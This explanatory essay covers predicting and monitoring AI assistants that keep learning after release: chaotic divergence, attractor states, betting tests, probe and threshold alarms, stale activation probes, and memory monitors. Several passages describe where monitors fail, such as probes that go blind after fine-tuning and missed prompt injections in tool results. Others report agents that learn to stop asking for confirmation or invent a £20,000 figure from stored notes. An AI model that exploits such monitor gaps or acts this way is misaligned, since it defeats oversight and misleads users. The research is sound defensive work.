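As a toy example, suppose an assistant's state is a number between 0 and 1. Each session doubles the number and drops any whole-number part, so 0.6 becomes 0.2. The assistant asks for confirmation whenever its state is above 0.5. If one copy starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3001, they make the same choices for ten sessions. After the eleventh, their states are about 0.40 and 0.60, and only the second copy asks for confirmation.

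In a chaotic system, a small initial difference $\delta_0$ grows roughly as

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. In the example it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per session. More precise measurement helps surprisingly little. Measuring the state 1,000 times more precisely extends a reliable forecast by only about ten sessions, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000.

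Language models show some of this sensitivity. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes how a tiny change to a model's internal numbers can stay hidden until it alters one token, after which the text quickly diverges from what the model would have written without the change. Rounding errors may be enough to cause this. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) identifies one regime where rounding errors dominate, another where outputs stay exactly the same, and a third where real differences between inputs outweigh the errors. However, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent for text generation.

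Responses can also differ in wording without differing in behaviour, since two refusals may hardly share a sentence. Monitoring requires knowing whether differences in the profile grow, and there is little evidence on that. Ye and colleagues got varying results from identical note-taking agents, but this does not show that the differences keep growing.

A system that behaves partly at random can still be chaotic. Randomness can make its long-run averages predictable, much as climate is easier to predict than weather, but those averages are of little use for predicting what one user's assistant will do next month. One pair of diverging histories is enough to show that a system is chaotic in some states, but ruling out chaos entirely would require a guarantee about every state the system could reach.

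### Several stable end states

An attractor is a state, or group of states, that a system tends to settle into from nearby starting points. If a system has several attractors, simulations that start near one may reveal nothing about the others. The system can therefore be easy to forecast in every simulation and still end up in a state that none of them reached.

Suppose that some of an agent's notes advise it to check with the user and the rest advise it to go ahead. Every night, software rewrites the notes. For each new note, it picks three old ones at random and keeps the advice of the majority. If a share $x$ of the notes say "go ahead", the share the next day will be about

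$$3x^2 - 2x^3$$

If the share starts at 40%, it falls to 35%, then 28%, and reaches about 0.2% after six nights. If it starts at 60%, it rises to 99.8% in the same time. A developer whose simulated users all start below 50% will see the agent become cautious in every simulation. But if one real user in 10,000 starts above 50%, a service with a million users will have about 100 agents that almost never check.

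Conversations between language models show something similar. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation drifted towards a style typical of that model, and repeated runs ended similarly. They also cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

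These results mostly show one end state per model, but different models also moved each other away from their usual end states. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced the others, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This is a problem for simulations in which a language model plays the user, because the system may settle into a state that depends on the simulated user and that real people would not produce.

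### Designing systems that are easier to predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest four ways to make a learning system easier to evaluate. The first is to use contractive updates, which shrink the difference between two copies of the system that receive the same inputs. If each session halves the difference, a difference of 0.1 falls to about 0.0001 after ten sessions. Contractive updates prevent chaos and keep the same stream of experience from leading to different end states.

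Contractive updates have a serious drawback, though. If one copy of a system differs from another because it learned something, the updates erase that difference too, so a fully contractive system cannot keep a lesson for long unless later experience renews it. A developer might therefore apply contractive updates to general tendencies, such as how cautious an agent is, and store facts separately.

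The second suggestion concerns the system's motives for exploring. Curiosity makes the system more sensitive to small differences, but leads it to states that tests would otherwise miss. A drive to avoid surprise makes it steadier, but may trap it in one end state. The third suggestion is to limit the system's total experience. If forecasts are reliable for only 30 sessions, the developer could pause learning after 30 until someone retests the system. The fourth is a circuit breaker that pauses learning or restores an earlier state when a monitor detects that the system is becoming hard to predict.

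A system's design seems to affect which kind of trajectory it follows. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) discusses earlier work on models that repeatedly process their own output. In that work, the text converged, oscillated or kept wandering, depending on the prompt and the loop.

Perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaos and multiple end states. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this, and that their proposed experiments would provide the evidence. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the method will work. They also consider the objection that developers already look for possible behaviours by fine-tuning models and attacking them before release. They answer that those tests have the same aim but do not cover the particular experiences a system will have in use.

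Output filters alone may not be enough. They still help against harms that learning does not change, such as toxic language, but they may miss a new ability or catch it too late. In traditional online learning, evaluators can run a full set of tests after each step, but a general-purpose assistant has too many tasks and users for that. The remedies are also voluntary, and a developer may not want to limit learning that customers like.

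### A betting test that allows constant checking

Once a system is in use, a developer can watch for a rise in its failure rate. But repeating an ordinary statistical test produces too many false alarms, as it does with frequent updates.

A betting test avoids this problem. Suppose tests before release showed that an agent fails on at most 1% of requests, and the developer wants to know if the rate has risen to about 5%. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on every request. A failure multiplies the gambler's money by $0.05/0.01 = 5$, and a success multiplies it by $0.95/0.99$, or about 0.96. If the failure rate is still 1%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is

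$$0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.95}{0.99} = 1$$

After $n$ requests and $k$ failures, the gambler has

$$W_n = 5^k \left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{n-k}$$

The developer raises an alarm if this ever reaches 20 dollars. If 100 gamblers play fair games with one dollar each, they can expect to finish with a total of no more than 100 dollars. If each stops on reaching 20 dollars, on average no more than five can reach it. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs and however often the developer checks it.

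Suppose the agent fails on requests 20, 45, 60 and 80.

| Failed request | Money before | Money after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 45 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| 80 | 5.4 | 27.2 |

The alarm sounds at request 80. The calculation requires only that the chance of failure on the next request is at most 1%, whatever has happened so far. The requests need not be independent, and the test is suitable for a system that changes between them.

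The bet still has to be tuned to the size of the change it is meant to detect. At a true failure rate of 5%, the test takes between 73 and 112 requests on average to raise an alarm. If the rate rises only to 2%, the gambler tends to lose money and the alarm may never sound. A bet tuned to 2% would work, but would need at least 765 requests on average. A long good record also delays detection, because after 1,000 requests at the tested rate the gambler typically has almost nothing left and would need hundreds more requests at the 5% rate to recover. The developer can start a new bet every week, but then has to allow for false alarms from each one.

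Testing each user's assistant separately takes more evidence. With a million assistants, a threshold of 20 dollars could produce up to 50,000 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 20 million dollars. Because winnings multiply, reaching 20 million dollars takes only about five or six times as many requests as reaching 20, but that may still be more than some users ever make.

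*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a bet of this kind to stop coding agents that were likely to fail. The method counted warning signs at each step, which can include repeated actions and failed tool calls. On a set of software repairs, it saved 34% of the tokens but stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. Its guarantee assumes that future runs will not differ systematically from past ones, and a system that learns may break that assumption.

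### Monitoring without knowing which answers are wrong

Developers often cannot tell which of a system's answers were failures. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes bounds on a model's error rate that remain valid at every check, but calculating them requires the correct answers. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to image classifiers that keep updating their weights on unlabelled images.

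The monitor uses each classifier's uncertainty as a substitute for its errors. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on average error since release exceeds the upper bound on the original error by more than a set margin. The alarm sounded in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method when the pictures were severely distorted, and did not sound when the pictures had not changed. It also detected a classifier that had collapsed into putting every picture in the same class.

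The threshold for "uncertain" could not stay fixed, because some adaptation methods train a model to be more certain. A failing model may therefore look more confident than the original. So the researchers recalibrated the threshold for each new version on the same 1,000 labelled pictures. Even then, uncertainty worked poorly as a signal for methods that adapted only the last layer, and the researchers had to use a different one.

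An average over the whole period since release can also be slow to reflect a change. If a model performs normally for 1,000 steps and its error then rises by ten percentage points, the average takes another 1,000 steps to rise by five. *WATCH* (2025) describes a related betting method that adapts to mild changes in the data and aims to raise an alarm quickly for harmful ones.

For language models, a simpler method may do nearly as well. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, had a second model score each answer for safety as the first model wrote it. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, a developer collects $n$ safe answers and finds the highest one that satisfies

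$$\frac{\text{number of safe answers flagged} + 1}{n + 1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted false-alarm rate. With 99 safe answers and a limit of 10%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them.

On mathematics problems, monitors that used sequential tests caught more wrong solutions in total, but the simple threshold caught them earlier, about halfway through the solution. The quality of the scores mattered more than the statistical method. The monitor caught almost all the harmful conversations in one set, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, but less than 80% in another, where the scoring model was general-purpose. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, it caught over 90% of wrong mathematical solutions with a specialised scoring model, but only about half when it relied on the first model's confidence.

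The guarantee holds only if the answers used for calibration resemble those the system gives in use. New kinds of request can break this condition for a fixed model, and a learning system can also break it by answering the same kinds of request differently.

### When internal signals make usable alarms

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers often measure a probe's quality by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random unsafe case above a random safe one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm.

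An agent gives its monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a safe task with ten checks will set off the alarm about 40% of the time. Data is also scarce. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent safe cases, even if none of them raises an alarm, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

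Gao tested probes on an agent that read tool results containing hidden malicious instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%. When Gao set the limit at 10%, two other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. In a test with a different agent, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, too few for the procedure to set a threshold.

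Probes did help on other tasks. At the 5% limit, adding activations to a monitor that used only visible text raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64%, and prediction of refusals from 61% to 72%. The agents in these tests used small models, and the test with 38 unsafe cases fell just short of the 40 Gao had required in advance.

Independent cases are especially hard to get for personal assistants. One user's assistant has only one history, and 59 conversations from it are not independent because they share the same stored notes. A developer can calibrate the alarm on other users' assistants, but then has to assume that this user's assistant has not learned to behave differently from them.

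### Why an old monitor goes stale

A monitor built for one version of a system may give wrong results on the next. Suppose harmful requests produce the activation $(1, 0)$ in the original model, and a probe raises an alarm when the first number exceeds 0.7. If an update rotates the model's internal representations by 60 degrees, the same requests now produce about $(0.5, 0.87)$. The signal is as strong as before, but the probe raises no alarm because the first number is now below 0.7.

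In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, with about two billion and seven billion weights, and tested the same probes after the models changed. When the weights were stored at lower precision, accuracy dropped sharply in at most 3.3% of cases. After fine-tuning, it dropped sharply in between 43% and 54% of cases, and about one probe in seven became unusable.

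Probes for private information lost the most accuracy, while probes for refusal were fairly stable. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still there in a different form. Duan also tried a simple repair, which was to run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and work out how to convert the new activations back to the old form. This was enough in all 111 cases that needed repair.

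The repair requires a copy of the old model, and someone has to know that the probe needs repair, because a stale probe's output doesn't show that it is stale. If a system updates its weights after every session, the developer would have to check its probes after every session too.

Stored notes cause a different problem. They don't change the weights, so a given text still produces the same activations. But they change the text the model receives, and the resulting activations may differ from any the developer used to set the alarm. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a similar problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such a monitor may keep flagging situations the system has since learned to handle, while missing new kinds of failure.

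### What a monitor can read in each store

Text is the easiest kind of memory to check because a person can read it directly. Other stores, such as a trained KV cache or the running sum in linear attention, hold vectors (lists of numbers) that have meaning only within the model that uses them.

| Where the lesson is stored | Can a person read it? | How can a developer remove one lesson? | What can a monitor check? |
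|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Yes, but not always their effect | Delete the note and everything derived from it | Each new note, and which notes the system retrieves |
| Vectors | Not directly | Delete its entry, if it has one | Behaviour with and without the stored vectors |
| Weights | Not directly | Restore an earlier snapshot, or retrain without the lesson | Behaviour, and activations with an up-to-date probe |

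Even when a system stores its notes as text, it may use vectors to search them. A developer can then read the notes that the search returned but may not understand why it returned them. A note may also affect the model's output without appearing in its written reasoning.

Checking an agent's notes as it retrieves them can give a warning before it answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the current request with the retrieved notes and checks for problems such as another person's details. It caught 97.0% and 98.4% of memory-related violations in two sets of new tests. When the monitor finds a risk, the system can remove the suspect notes, answer without memory or ask for verification.

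However, a note can be accurate and harmless by itself and still lead to a bad answer. In one of their examples, an assistant processed two emails about severance pay, one offering £15,000 and the other £25,000. It stored the summary that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000, and someone reading that summary would have found nothing obviously wrong. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

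The effects of stored preferences can be just as hard to see. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in every model tested, stored preferences changed how agents used their tools, even when only a small fraction of the retrieved notes were biased.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another kind of error, in which stored knowledge can drift from the original record as software repeatedly summarises it. "Prefers short answers when busy" might become "prefers short answers" and then "does not want explanations". Each version is easy to read, but the developer can detect the change only by comparing it with the original conversation, and so has to keep that conversation.

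*DriftGuard* (2026) judges stored memories by their effects rather than their content. It compares paired runs of an agent to check first whether a memory changes the agent's next action, including its choice of tool and the settings it uses. It then checks whether that change affects security or the success of the task. A memory may change the next action without doing harm.

Paired runs can detect a problem that nobody would notice by reading the note, but only in the tasks that someone runs. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, permission to stop asking for confirmation came from minor chores. Paired runs on another chore might show only that the agent had skipped an unnecessary question. The danger would appear only if someone also tested the note on a task such as a large payment.
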